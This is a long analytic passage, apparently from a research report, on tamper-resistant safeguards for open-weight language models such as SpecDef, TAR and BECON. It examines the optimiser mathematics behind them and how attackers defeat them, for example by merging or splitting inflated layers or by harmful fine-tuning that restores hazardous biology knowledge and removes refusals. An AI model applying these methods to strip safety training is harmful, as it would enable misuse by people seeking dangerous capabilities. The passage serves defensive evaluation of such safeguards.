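Zheng and colleagues' immunisation is also a change of coordinates, but chosen to raise κ instead of lowering it. Their extractor, here written E, changes the harmful Hessian from K_harm to EᵀK_harm E. The attacker has E because it is released with the model. If E is invertible, preconditioning with P = EᵀE restores the κ the harmful task had on the raw inputs, which was 1 in the earlier two-feature example.

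### Rotating the quadratic

A full P has an entry for every pair of parameters, so most optimisers use a diagonal one, with a single scale factor per parameter. For the quadratic above a diagonal P is enough, because H is itself diagonal. Now rotate the quadratic by 45 degrees. The Hessian becomes

[50.5  49.5]
[49.5  50.5]

The bowl has the same shape and κ is still 100, but the steep direction is now (1, 1) and the flat one is (1, −1). Scaling by the diagonal divides both curvatures by 50.5, so κ stays at 100. Unequal scale factors would increase κ. The rotation does not affect plain gradient descent, momentum or Newton's method.

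Podorozhny measures how well a Hessian lines up with the coordinates by its diagonal mass, the share of the sum of its squared entries that comes from the diagonal. The diagonal mass is 1 for the original quadratic and 0.51 for the rotated one. In small networks trained to represent images and shapes, Adam's scaling reduced κ by factors of 16 to 887 where alignment was good. In the test problems with strong coupling between parameters, the diagonal mass was at most 0.04.

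A theorem by van der Sluis, which Podorozhny uses, limits how much a better diagonal preconditioner could help. Scaling by the Hessian's diagonal gives a κ within a factor m of the best any diagonal can achieve, where m is the largest number of non-zero entries in a row. In the rotated example m is 2, but in a network where each parameter interacts with millions of others, m is in the millions, so the theorem does not rule out a much better diagonal.

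The standard coordinates of language model parameters suit Adam fairly well. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam did significantly worse at training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 when the model's parameters were rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that random rotations hurt Adam more when they mix parameters from a wider part of the network, while rotations confined to the weights of one output neuron did little harm. Some structured rotations improved training, so an attacker may also be able to find coordinates that suit Adam better than the standard ones.

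Rearranging the parameters would not help a defender. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tests this on a small sensing task. Reordering the starting parameters or flipping their signs left Adam's path unchanged up to rounding error. After a general rotation, its parameters differed by up to 91% within 40 steps, and the matrix it fitted changed by about a third. None of these changes affected gradient descent.

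SpecDef inflates singular directions, which are usually mixtures of coordinates. In the two-channel example with α = 100, suppose the attacker trains every entry of the inflated matrix and of the layer that cancels it. Suppose also that the inputs spread equally in both directions and the model is near a good fit. Then κ is about 10,000 among the directions that change the output. Scaling by the diagonal reduces κ to 1 if the channels lie along the coordinate axes, but leaves it unchanged if they are turned by 45 degrees.

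The scaling helps even in the rotated case. The four directions that change the output have curvatures of about 10,001, 10,000, 2 and 1 before scaling, and 4, 2, 2 and 0.0004 afterwards. This leaves one slow direction instead of two, so an attacker who does not need that direction avoids the slowdown, although κ has not changed.

### What each optimiser can correct

#### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and takes the step

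−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without the averaging in m, this is gradient descent with a diagonal preconditioner whose entries are √v + ε. Podorozhny treats these entries as constant over short stretches of training, because v changes slowly.

The entries depend on gradients, which reflect distance from the minimum as well as curvature. At x = 1, y = 1 on the original quadratic, the gradients are 100 and 1, which happen to equal the curvatures, and Adam's first step with η = 1 lands on the minimum. At x = 0.01, y = 1, both gradients are 1, so Adam scales them equally and does not correct for the difference in curvature. On the rotated quadratic, the gradients at the point corresponding to x = 1, y = 1 are about 71.4 and 70.0. Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, which is entirely along the steep direction and leaves the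 error along the flat direction unchanged.

*Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (Das, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves results on how many steps Adam without momentum needs on a quadratic with d parameters. If the Hessian is diagonal and the starting point is random, then with a fixed probability such as 3/4, the number of steps grows with the smaller of d and the condition number κ, ignoring logarithmic factors. For gradient descent, the number of steps grows with κ.

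For other Hessians, Das and colleagues' bound for Adam is at most of the order of κ after diagonal scaling, multiplied by the ratio of the largest diagonal entry to the smallest. In the rotated example this product is 100 × 1, so Adam's guarantee is no better than gradient descent's. The product can exceed the original κ. Das and colleagues also found experimentally that Adam can be slower than gradient descent on a strongly non-diagonal Hessian.

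Their favourable result for diagonal Hessians has limited relevance here. It requires a version of Adam with a different ε for each coordinate, and without that the bound returns to κ. And with billions of parameters, the smaller of d and κ is κ unless κ is also in the billions.

#### Sophia and AdaHessian

AdaHessian estimates the Hessian's diagonal with Hutchinson's method, which draws a vector z of random +1s and −1s, computes Hz and multiplies the result entry by entry with z. The average over many draws approaches the diagonal of H. On the original quadratic, every draw gives exactly 100 and 1, so AdaHessian has the right scale even at x = 0.01, y = 1, where Adam has the wrong one. On the rotated quadratic, each draw gives either 100 for both parameters or 1 for both. The average is 50.5 for both, so AdaHessian scales them equally and no longer corrects for the difference in curvature.

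Sophia estimates the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian by squaring gradients computed with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. This estimate leaves out the residual part of the Hessian, whose size Rosati and colleagues bound in their main theorem.

#### Muon

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix, computes that average's singular value decomposition USVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the update direction. This gives every singular direction a step of the same size. In practice, Muon avoids computing the decomposition by approximating UVᵀ with a Newton–Schulz iteration.

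Suppose the gradient of a two-by-two weight matrix has diagonal entries of 50.5 and off-diagonal entries of 49.5, so its singular values are 100 and 1. Adam's first step changes all four entries equally, which moves the weights only in the direction with singular value 100. Muon's step is a multiple of the identity matrix, which moves the weights equally in both directions. Muon can therefore correct unevenness within a weight matrix that a diagonal method such as Adam misses.

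But Muon does not correct for differences between matrices. After SpecDef with α = 100, an update to the cancelling layer can change the output 100 times as much as an equally large update to the inflated layer. An attacker who uses a single learning rate for both layers has to choose one small enough for the cancelling layer.

To argue that SpecDef works against Muon too, Rosati and colleagues cite a known convergence bound. Without gradient noise, the average gradient over T steps is at most of order √(nRL/T), where n is a dimension of the weight matrix and R is the excess loss at the start. They conclude that raising L slows Muon down because L appears in the bound, but this is again only an upper bound.

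In a three-layer network small enough to compute the whole Hessian, Rosati and colleagues found that the sharpest curvature after SpecDef was in blocks that couple different layers. Diagonal and layer-by-layer methods both miss this coupling. In the two-channel example, by contrast, the sharpest curvature near a good fit is within the cancelling layer's own block, so a separate full preconditioner for each layer would reduce κ to 1, even with the channels rotated. The success of layer-by-layer methods could therefore depend on the network.

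### Small gradients

If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, m and √v both shrink a thousandfold and Adam's step stays the same, apart from the effect of ε. This is a problem for defences that rely on keeping harmful gradients small, such as BECON. Nguyen and colleagues prove their bounds for gradient descent, but the attackers in their open-weight tests use AdamW.

For example, if the curvature along y in the original quadratic is reduced from 1 to 0.01, gradient descent starting at x = 0, y = 1 with η = 1/100 moves y by only 0.0001 in the first step. Adam with the same η moves y by 0.01, the same as before the change. The minimum number of steps derived earlier for gradient descent does not apply to Adam, because the derivation assumes that a small gradient produces a small step.

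The cancellation fails when the gradient's entries are as small as ε, which is usually 10⁻⁸. A gradient with norm 0.001 spread evenly over 8 billion parameters has entries of about that size. This protects the model little, because an attacker can enlarge the gradients by multiplying the loss by a constant.

Noise is a better reason to think a plateau could slow Adam. If the gradient alternates between 1.01 and −0.99 from batch to batch, its mean is 0.01 but √v is about 1, so Adam's average step is only 1% of η. A constant gradient of 0.01 would produce a full step. BECON may create such noise, since its objective rewards a large gradient on one group of harmful examples while keeping the average small. An attacker can reduce the noise with larger batches, but each step then takes more compute.

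Adam also cannot supply directional information that the gradient lacks. On a plateau of a non-convex loss, its full-sized steps may not move the weights in a useful direction, but they take them further across the plateau than gradient descent would, and the gradients beyond it may be large.

### Solving the last layer exactly

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need gradient descent at all. Suppose they train only a linear output layer w with squared loss, on features Φ and targets y. The loss is ½‖Φw − y‖², and setting its gradient to zero gives

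ΦᵀΦ w = Φᵀy

This is a system of linear equations with a single solution if ΦᵀΦ is invertible. With 4,096 features, ΦᵀΦ has about 17 million entries, and a laptop can solve the system in seconds. Newton's method gives the same solution in one step.

This is the attacker in Zheng and colleagues' theory. Their immunised extractor makes gradient descent slow on this problem, but the direct solution takes the same number of operations whatever κ is. A large κ only reduces the solution's accuracy, by roughly one decimal digit for each factor of ten. Double-precision numbers have about 16 digits, so κ would have to approach 10¹⁶ to prevent a direct solution, provided the features are accurate.

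Classifiers more often use cross-entropy loss, which has no such formula. But that loss is still convex for a linear layer, and Newton's method usually minimises it in a few steps. The shortcut does not extend to a deep network whose layers are all trained together.

### Memory and precision

A defender can reply that full preconditioning is impossible for a language model. The matrix has d² entries for d parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or 128 exabytes at two bytes each. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* calls applying a full d × d matrix computationally infeasible even for the 125-million-parameter GPT-2, and uses a rotation composed of many small ones instead.

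The attacker may not need the whole Hessian. According to Podorozhny, multiplying the Hessian by one vector takes about as much compute as two gradients and doesn't require storing the Hessian. The attacker can use repeated products to find the steepest directions, then correct only those. Another option is a factorised preconditioner, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer stores two matrices, each the same size as the layer. Memory limits rule out exact Newton steps on a large model but still allow many approximations.

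Finite precision is harder to overcome. Suppose the steep curvature of the rotated quadratic is 10⁸ instead of 100, and the errors along the steep and flat directions are both 1. The two gradient entries are then about 70,710,679 and 70,710,677. The flat error appears only in the difference between them, but 32-bit numbers of this size are 8 apart, so both entries round to the same value and no preconditioner can recover the difference. The flat error can be detected again once the steep error is small, but noisy gradients may keep the steep error from shrinking far enough.

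Without the rotation, the two gradients would be 10⁸ and 1 in separate entries, and rounding would not erase either. Limited precision therefore protects the defender mainly when steep and flat directions are mixtures of the same parameters. The attacker can switch to 64-bit arithmetic, which easily distinguishes the two rotated entries but is slower and uses more memory.

The defender's model also has to run in finite precision, so rounding could spoil SpecDef's cancellation. Rosati and colleagues report almost no loss of ability even at α = 1 billion, so rounding was evidently not a problem in those tests.

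They also argue that repairs that need little compute fail for numerical reasons. Scaling the inflated layers down leaves other singular values so small that training becomes unstable, and quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) cannot cover the necessary range. They tried both but omitted the results because the model immediately became numerically unstable, so readers have no figures for judging how general the failure is.

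### Third derivatives

Rosati and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that SpecDef can slow even exact Newton steps. Newton's method reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step because the Hessian is the same everywhere. On other losses the Hessian changes as the parameters move. Let L₂ be an upper bound on how fast it changes, which is a bound on the third derivative, and let μ be the smallest curvature at the minimum. From a starting point within a distance ρ of the minimum, where ρ is less than μ/L₂, each step satisfies

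‖θ_(k+1) − θ*‖ ≤ L₂ / (2(μ − L₂ρ)) · ‖θ_k − θ*‖²

For μ = 1, L₂ = 1 and a starting distance of 0.1, the distance is at most 0.0056 after one step and about 0.00002 after two. If L₂ is 100, the formula guarantees progress only from within about 0.0067 of the minimum, so it gives no guarantee for a start at 0.1. Rosati and colleagues argue that inflating singular values raises L₂ and so slows second-order methods, because third derivatives of a network also contain products of weight matrices.

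They concede that their theoretical guarantees are "permissive", meaning that larger singular values allow a larger L₂ but need not cause one. Their lower bound on the third derivative is one term minus another, and the second can cancel the first. When they increased one factor 100,000-fold in a numerical check, the third derivative's largest singular value rose from 1.27 to about 134,000. But that factor contains the slopes of activation functions and no weights, and they held the subtracted term fixed. Inflating a weight matrix could increase the subtracted term too.

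A more basic objection is that Newton's method is unaffected by a linear change of coordinates, and SpecDef amounts to one. Take a network with two weights, c and w, whose product should be 1.5, with squared-error loss. One Newton step from c = 1, w = 1 gives c = w = 4/3, so the product is 1.78. SpecDef with α = 100 would start from c = 1/100, w = 100. One Newton step from there also gives a product of 1.78, and the products match at every later step. Yet one of the third derivatives at the start is 200 instead of 2, so L₂ has grown without slowing Newton's method.

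The same holds for full matrices. Inserting an identity layer and then inflating one matrix while shrinking the other changes the parameters linearly and leaves the loss unchanged. In exact arithmetic, undamped Newton's method therefore produces the same sequence of outputs with and without the inflation, wherever its steps are defined.

The convergence bound does not strictly apply to such a network, because it assumes positive curvature in every direction at the minimum, and splitting one layer into two always creates directions in which the output does not change.

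If SpecDef slows second-order methods in practice, the cause must therefore be their departures from exact Newton steps. Attackers need some damping (a constant added to the curvature) to cope with flat directions and to avoid being drawn to saddle points, and damping does depend on the coordinates. Diagonal and layer-by-layer approximations also depend on them. A better approximation could reduce these obstacles, whereas a limit set by third derivatives would have applied to every Newton-type method.

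### Worst-case rates and a particular loss

An optimiser with a better worst-case rate can still be slower on a given problem. From x = 1, y = 1 on the original quadratic, gradient descent can bring the loss below 0.5 in one step, as shown earlier. Heavy-ball momentum, tuned for κ = 100, first raises the loss from 50.5 to almost 690 and takes 32 steps to bring it below 0.5. Its tuning balances the steep and flat directions over many steps, but nearly all the loss here is along the steep one.

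Rosati and colleagues leave adaptive methods out of their main analysis because their guaranteed rates are no better than Nesterov's and still depend on L. Those guarantees cover a whole class of losses, and the methods can still differ on a particular loss. On the unrotated quadratic, diagonal scaling takes one step, while momentum takes dozens. Every gradient-only method is slow on some losses, but not necessarily the same ones. A defender therefore needs a loss on which every optimiser an attacker might try is slow, starting from the point where the attack begins.

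Measurements on the actual loss can help tell these cases apart. Podorozhny tuned Adam over a wide range of learning rates and found that it reached a very low loss on some ill-conditioned problems but stalled at a much higher loss than the second-order methods on others. Where it stalled, κ was still 100,000 to a million after Adam's scaling, so even ideal momentum would have left a factor of about 300 to 1,000.

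Podorozhny also measured how much of the squared gradient lay in almost flat directions, where the curvature was less than 0.1% of the largest. In one network trained to represent a shape, this share reached 69% partway through training, which looked like a stall. The share had returned to zero by the end because Adam eventually made progress in those directions.

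## A proof that the slowdown can be undone, and its price in compute

An attacker who keeps the same optimiser can still rebuild the network before training starts. In 2025 Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented an early form of SpecDef in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, describing it as a "lock" that makes training on any task too slow and unstable to converge. By February 2026 much of the same group had proved that an attacker can undo this kind of slowdown by making the model larger. Rosati and colleagues now claim that SpecDef works only where nobody is trying to defeat it, and they argue that a broad class of other defences has the same limit.

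### Why unlimited curvature has to come from the weights

The second derivatives of a network's output are built from its inputs, its weights, and the first and second derivatives of its activation functions. In the earlier network with one weight per layer, for example, the entry for θ₁ and θ₃ was θ₂x. If no input is larger than some constant c, x can contribute at most a factor of c. Common activation functions have first and second derivatives of about 1 or less, so they cannot contribute much either, and only the weights can grow without limit.

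Rosati and colleagues prove a formal version of this. They consider changes to a network that keep its outputs the same and can raise the Hessian's largest singular value above any chosen level. If the inputs are bounded and the activation functions are of the kind just described, every such change must be a change to the weight matrices.

These assumptions are mild for standard models. Pixel values and token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens in a language model) are bounded, and any finite training set has a largest input. GELU and Swish, two activation functions common in language models, nearly satisfy the slope condition. Attention layers also fit the assumptions, because their bounds depend on their own weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues expect exceptions only in very unusual architectures.

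The phrase "any chosen level" limits the theorem more than the assumptions do. The theorem does not cover sources of curvature that have a ceiling, even a high one, but a defender only needs enough curvature to exhaust a particular attacker's budget. The theorem also concerns only the largest curvature. It does not apply when a defender raises κ by shrinking the smallest curvature, which is part of what Zheng and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues try to do.

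### Splitting a large matrix

Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended network. An attacker can replace a matrix with a product of two matrices and leave the outputs unchanged. If the original matrix has largest singular value M and one factor has largest singular value r, the other needs at least M/r. The larger of the two is as small as possible when r = M/r, so r = √M. With k factors the best value is

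M^(1/k)

which the attacker reaches by giving each factor the k-th root of every singular value. No other split into k matrices does better, because the largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the factors' largest singular values.

For M = 10⁶, the largest singular value of each factor is 1,000 with two factors, 100 with three and about 32 with four, so the first extra matrix brings by far the biggest reduction. A network with n layers needs at most (k − 1)n extra matrices, which makes the model roughly k times as large.

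Rosati and colleagues describe this as a linear cost, meaning linear in k. Growth in M favours the attacker, because the k needed to reduce the inflation to a fixed level grows only with the logarithm of M. Reducing it to about 32 takes four factors when M is 10⁶ and eight when M is 10¹². The defender has to square the inflation to double the size of the attacker's model, and can't do so indefinitely because the released model must still run in finite precision.

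#### Singular values and curvature

The theorem limits the singular values of individual matrices, but training speed depends on the curvature of the loss, and lowering the singular values does not always lower the curvature. In the earlier two-channel example, the inflated channel has a weight of 100 followed by a cancelling weight of 1/100. Near a good fit the curvature is about 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the cancelling weight, because a small change to that weight is multiplied by 100 in the output.

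Splitting the weight of 100 into 10 × 10 makes the largest weight ten times smaller but leaves the curvature at about 10,000, because a change to the cancelling weight is still multiplied by 10 × 10 = 100. If the attacker also splits the cancelling weight into 1/10 × 1/10, the curvature falls to about 200.

The theorem's count of (k − 1)n extra layers allows the attacker to split every layer, including the cancelling ones. But the theorem uses a layer's largest singular value as its measure, and this is normally 1 in a cancelling layer, which gives no reason to split it. In a further proof, Rosati and colleagues try to connect the split to the Hessian with an upper bound that multiplies the singular values of all the matrices in a block. Splitting one of those matrices leaves that product unchanged, as in the example. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the attack restores fast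 training.

### Merging the layers

An attacker can undo SpecDef as published without splitting anything. The cancelling layer comes directly after the inflated one, with no activation function between them, so multiplying the two matrices gives back the original matrix. In the example, this reduces the curvature from 10,000 back to 1. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef is "not secure" for this reason.

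Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do in well under a second. This requires no training and makes the model smaller. The attacker has to notice the extra layers, but they are part of the architecture, which anyone who runs the model must have.

A defender might hide the cancellation so that no obvious pair of layers remains. Rosati and colleagues think this may be possible but did not try it, because they expect splitting to defeat the hidden version too. The splitting theorem matters mainly for such hidden versions.

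Even there, the proof gives only an upper limit on the compute an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues consider attacks that need less compute unlikely, but merging is one such attack on their own method. A defender therefore cannot assume that the attacker must train a model k times as large.

SpecDef is vulnerable to this kind of repair because it keeps the model's outputs the same. Well-conditioned weights for the same function must exist, since the developer started with them, and the attacker only has to find them or something close to them. Defences that retrain the model give the attacker no such guarantee, because the released model computes a new function that may have no well-conditioned weights within easy reach.

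### The attack on one altered layer

Rosati and colleagues tested splitting on a Llama-3.1-8B model from which the unlearning method ELM had removed hazardous biological knowledge. They applied SpecDef to only one layer, because they lacked the compute for more on a model this size, and then ran a relearning attack at one learning rate. The table gives the number of steps until the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio or diverged, with the final score in brackets.

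| Layers added by the attacker | No inflation | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 (61%) | diverged at 10 (16%) | diverged at 10 (15%) | diverged at 10 (18%) |
| 1 | 80 (62%) | 130 (62%) | diverged at 10 (21%) | diverged at 10 (17%) |
| 2 | 30 (64%) | 80 (61%) | 100 (60%) | diverged at 10 (17%) |
| 3 | 80 (61%) | 30 (61%) | 30 (61%) | 30 (61%) |

Multipliers of 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁹ thus needed one, two and three added layers. This pattern fits a simple threshold on the inflation per factor, calculated by dividing the total equally among the factors. Training worked at about 316 per factor (α = 10⁵ with one added layer) and at every lower value, but diverged in every run at 1,000 or more. If the threshold stayed the same, α = 10¹² would need only one more layer than 10⁹.

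The step counts are less informative, because the runs without inflation took from 30 to 80 steps and Rosati and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs for this test. Still, with three added layers the attack took 30 steps at every multiplier, as few as the fastest run without inflation.

This attack needs very little extra compute when only one layer has been altered. If that layer is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, three more matrices of the same size add about 50 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model.

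### The attack on a fully altered model

Splitting takes much more compute when every layer is altered. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model with a safeguard that makes it return nothing in response to harmful requests. Without SpecDef, harmful fine-tuning removed the safeguard within ten steps, and more than 70% of the model's answers were then harmful. Applying SpecDef to all layers increased the model's size from 360 million to 876 million parameters.

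Rosati and colleagues report that undoing the defence took about 4 times as many parameters as the defended model at α = 10⁵, 6 times as many at 10⁶ and 10 times as many at 10⁷. At the highest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the average time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

The figure of ten does not match the reported parameter count for that setting, 4.99 billion, which is 5.7 times that of the defended model and about 14 times that of the original. Ten is more likely the number of matrices that replace each original one. SpecDef's extra layers hold about 516 million parameters, and nine such sets plus the original model's 360 million come to 5.0 billion.

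The memory figures of 1.63 GB and 9.30 GB appear to cover only the weights, since they match 876 million and 4.99 billion parameters at two bytes each (counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes). Full fine-tuning with AdamW also stores a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, so it would need at least four times as much memory at the same precision.

The compute required rose faster than the theorem suggests. If each factor could tolerate a fixed amount of inflation, as in the 8B test, a multiple of 4 at α = 10⁵ would become 4.8 at 10⁶ and 5.6 at 10⁷, but the reported multiples are 6 and 10. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together and produce large activations and gradients. Gradients also exploded during their attack on this model, which they did not see when they altered fewer layers. They tested only three settings on one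 small model, so it is hard to say how the required compute would continue to grow.

For this model, the extra compute is still small in absolute terms. A hundred steps at 7.5 seconds each take twelve and a half minutes, compared with four and a half minutes before the split. It could be an obstacle on larger models. If an 8-billion-parameter model also had to grow to 14 times its original size, the attacker would be training about 110 billion parameters. The weights alone would take up about 220 GB at two bytes each, so someone with one ordinary GPU could not train the model.

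But everyone who runs the released model needs some of this extra compute, because the defender has already more than doubled the model's size. An attacker can avoid all of it by merging the layers and fine-tuning the original 360 million parameters.

### Which defences the result covers

Rosati and colleagues describe the scope of their result inconsistently. In the main text, they write that any method that maximises the time needed to converge on a harmful goal is open to the splitting attack. They list "provably ruling out convergence-rate control as a path to security guarantees" as a main contribution. But in an appendix on earlier defences, they write that their framework does not rule out those defences "as a class".

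The appendix compares the singular values of the unprotected model's weight matrices with those of models protected by earlier methods, including TAR. The values were similar, and none of the methods produced one above about 15. An attacker gains almost nothing by splitting these matrices, because they have no large singular values to reduce.

According to Rosati and colleagues, these defences probably make the harmful loss flat in the directions the attacker needs, while steeper directions elsewhere keep the learning rate low. They tested this by doing the opposite of the splitting attack and inflating the singular values tenfold, which is too little to cause divergence in most cases. This undid most of the defences they tried. The result is good evidence that those particular defences are weak, but it comes from an experiment, not from either theorem.

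The two statements about scope are compatible if "convergence-rate control" means only raising the smoothness constant L. In that sense, the theorems cover SpecDef and any hidden variant of it, apart from the gap between singular values and curvature. The broader claim also depends on the premise that raising L is the only workable way to slow training.

Rosati and colleagues support this premise only with the process of elimination described earlier, which does not rule out other routes. Their account of the earlier defences contradicts the premise, since it describes models that slow training without a large L, though not very robustly.

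BECON, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, reaches its plateau of small harmful gradients by training, which changes the model's outputs. Neither theorem shows that an attacker can restore fast convergence on such a model by splitting matrices, but neither gives any reason to think BECON is secure. Tests with strong attacks are needed to find out whether it is.

### Accidents and determined attackers

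Rosati and colleagues see SpecDef as useful in the safety regime, where the concern is accidents. They claim only that it adds friction in the security regime, where attackers are motivated. They write that even the need for a large training budget deters only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons.

The protection against unskilled attackers may not last either. Once a model is public, one competent person can merge its layers and publish the result. Everyone else can then download a copy that trains normally, without understanding the defence or having to undo it themselves.

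In the safety regime, a company might fine-tune a model on harmless customer data and weaken its refusals without noticing, or train it with rewards that turn out to encourage unsafe behaviour. With SpecDef, such training would fail visibly instead of quietly removing the model's safeguards. Rosati and colleagues also suggest that developers could use such hardening to show responsibility and avoid liability.

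SpecDef also blocks the company's legitimate training. A customer who needs the fine-tuned model has a legitimate reason to merge the layers, but merging them leaves the safeguards as easy to lose as they were without SpecDef. The method suits a developer who wants people to run or study the published weights but not adapt them, a narrower use than most open-weight releases are meant for. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can tie the inflated directions to harmful data, with an approach like that of Zheng and colleagues, so that other training still works.

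They suggest seeking real security outside optimisation, through methods such as hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets the holder of encrypted data compute only approved functions of it. Both would restrict what people can do with the weights after downloading them, so a developer who adopted them would give up some of the openness that tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to preserve.

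## Experiments that give the attacker more steps, data and compute

An attacker whose first attempt fails can train for longer, collect more data or rent more computing power. TAR shows how much a claim of resistance depends on the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed the method, first claimed that it withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, then reduced the claim to hundreds.

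### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues train the model to produce random activations (the numbers a network computes between its layers) on hazardous text while still predicting harmless text as before. This safeguard alone lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to random guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

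The second stage consists of 750 rounds of training. In each round the defender

1. fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would
2. checks, at several points along this simulated attack, how well the copy predicts other hazardous text
3. adjusts the original model so that the attacked copy would predict that text worse, and so that the original still handles harmless text well.

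In symbols, the defender minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, E is the average over different attacks, L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

The exact gradient of the first term would require differentiating through the whole simulated attack, which may not be feasible for a model of this size, so TAR approximates it. For a one-step attack, θ′ = θ − η∇f(θ), the exact gradient is (I − ηH)∇L_TR(θ′), where H is the Hessian of the attacker's loss f. TAR drops the ηH, which is the only place where the curvature at the starting point enters the gradient. TAR therefore optimises for a starting point from which the simulated attacks all end badly for the attacker. Unlike the methods of Zheng and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, it doesn't directly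 reward bad conditioning.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success maximising the entropy of the model's predictions than maximising the attacker's own loss. When they maximised the loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell again. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. After training with the entropy objective, the simulated attacker's predictions stayed close to uniform for all 64 steps.

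The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 1,100. The same attack overcame LLMU, an older unlearning method, in under 20 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the attacks simulated during training from 8 to 64 steps, and found that longer simulated attacks made the plateau in the attacker's loss longer and higher.

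Training this protection takes 48,000 attack steps over 750 rounds, assuming one simulated attack per round. That is 96 times as many steps as in a 500-step attack. The defender does this training only once, but every attacker who downloads the model then faces a much smaller task than the defender did.

### The attacks in TAR's own tests

For biosecurity, the revised evaluation has 26 attacks of 500 steps each. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times and averaged the results. The attacks vary the data, learning rate, schedule, batch size and optimiser. Some use hazardous text that the defender never trained on. Two train a LoRA adapter, and the other 24 update all the weights.

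Twenty of the 26 attacks use AdamW. The other six use Adadelta, SGD with Nesterov momentum, or a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule. All the attacks draw on the same three learning rates, which limits the variety these six add. Adadelta and SGD normally need much higher rates than AdamW, so at these rates they may barely have changed the model. None of the attacks uses a curvature-aware optimiser.

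The attacks raised the TAR model's average score on WMDP-Bio from 28.1% to 35.2%, still far below the 61.6% for the first stage alone. But an attacker needs only one attack to work, and an average can hide a successful one. In the first version of the evaluation, the average was only 31.3%, even though Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged there that TAR was not robust to the two LoRA attacks, which someone with little GPU memory would probably try first.

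One of the stronger attacks used harmless and hazardous data in separate phases. It broke intermediate versions of TAR, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training. The score after attacks of this type then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that a defender can patch particular weaknesses. It also suggests that much of TAR's resistance depends on whether the defender anticipated the right kind of attack.

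The model also lost some general ability. Its MMLU score, excluding biosecurity-related subjects, fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. A weaker setting of the defence kept it at 62.5%, but the average score after attacks rose to 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked in the one case tested, where training on economics raised the economics score by five points and the WMDP-Bio score by only two. However, when TAR resists an attack, the model's general knowledge also tends to suffer, so an honest user whose data happen to contain hazardous biology could end up with a damaged model.

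TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Five attacks each made ten passes through 541 harmful conversations, or about 170 to 340 steps. Afterwards, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version's abstract claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The suite then had 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and a few for 5,000. The conference version's abstract claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

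In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues describe two faults they found after the first release. One was that the instruction data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress. This left the model vulnerable to certain prompts, even with its weights unchanged. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same settings, and the vulnerability disappeared.

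The other fault is more directly related to the number of steps. Fine-tuning software shuffles the training examples into an order set by a random seed. The software that Tamirisa and colleagues used replaced their seeds with a default, so every order in the test attacks had already come up during TAR's training. The model may therefore have learned to resist those particular orders. The team found the fault after an outside evaluation showed that the results changed with the order of the data.

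After correcting the fault, they repeated one 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The plateau held for about 500 steps in all five runs, and then the runs diverged. The revised evaluation stops at 500 steps, where the results are still consistent, so the later claim is better supported. However, the defence becomes unreliable just after that cut-off.

An attacker may need fewer than 500 steps to overcome TAR. When Rosati and colleagues retested it, their attacks raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio above 60% within about 130 steps at four of five learning rates.

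### What 500 steps amount to

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Two are for the forward pass, which needs one multiplication and one addition, and four are for the backward pass that computes the gradient. Most of TAR's test attacks use 64 sequences per step. If each sequence has 512 tokens, 500 steps cover about 16 million tokens, and for a model with 8 billion parameters the total is

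6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

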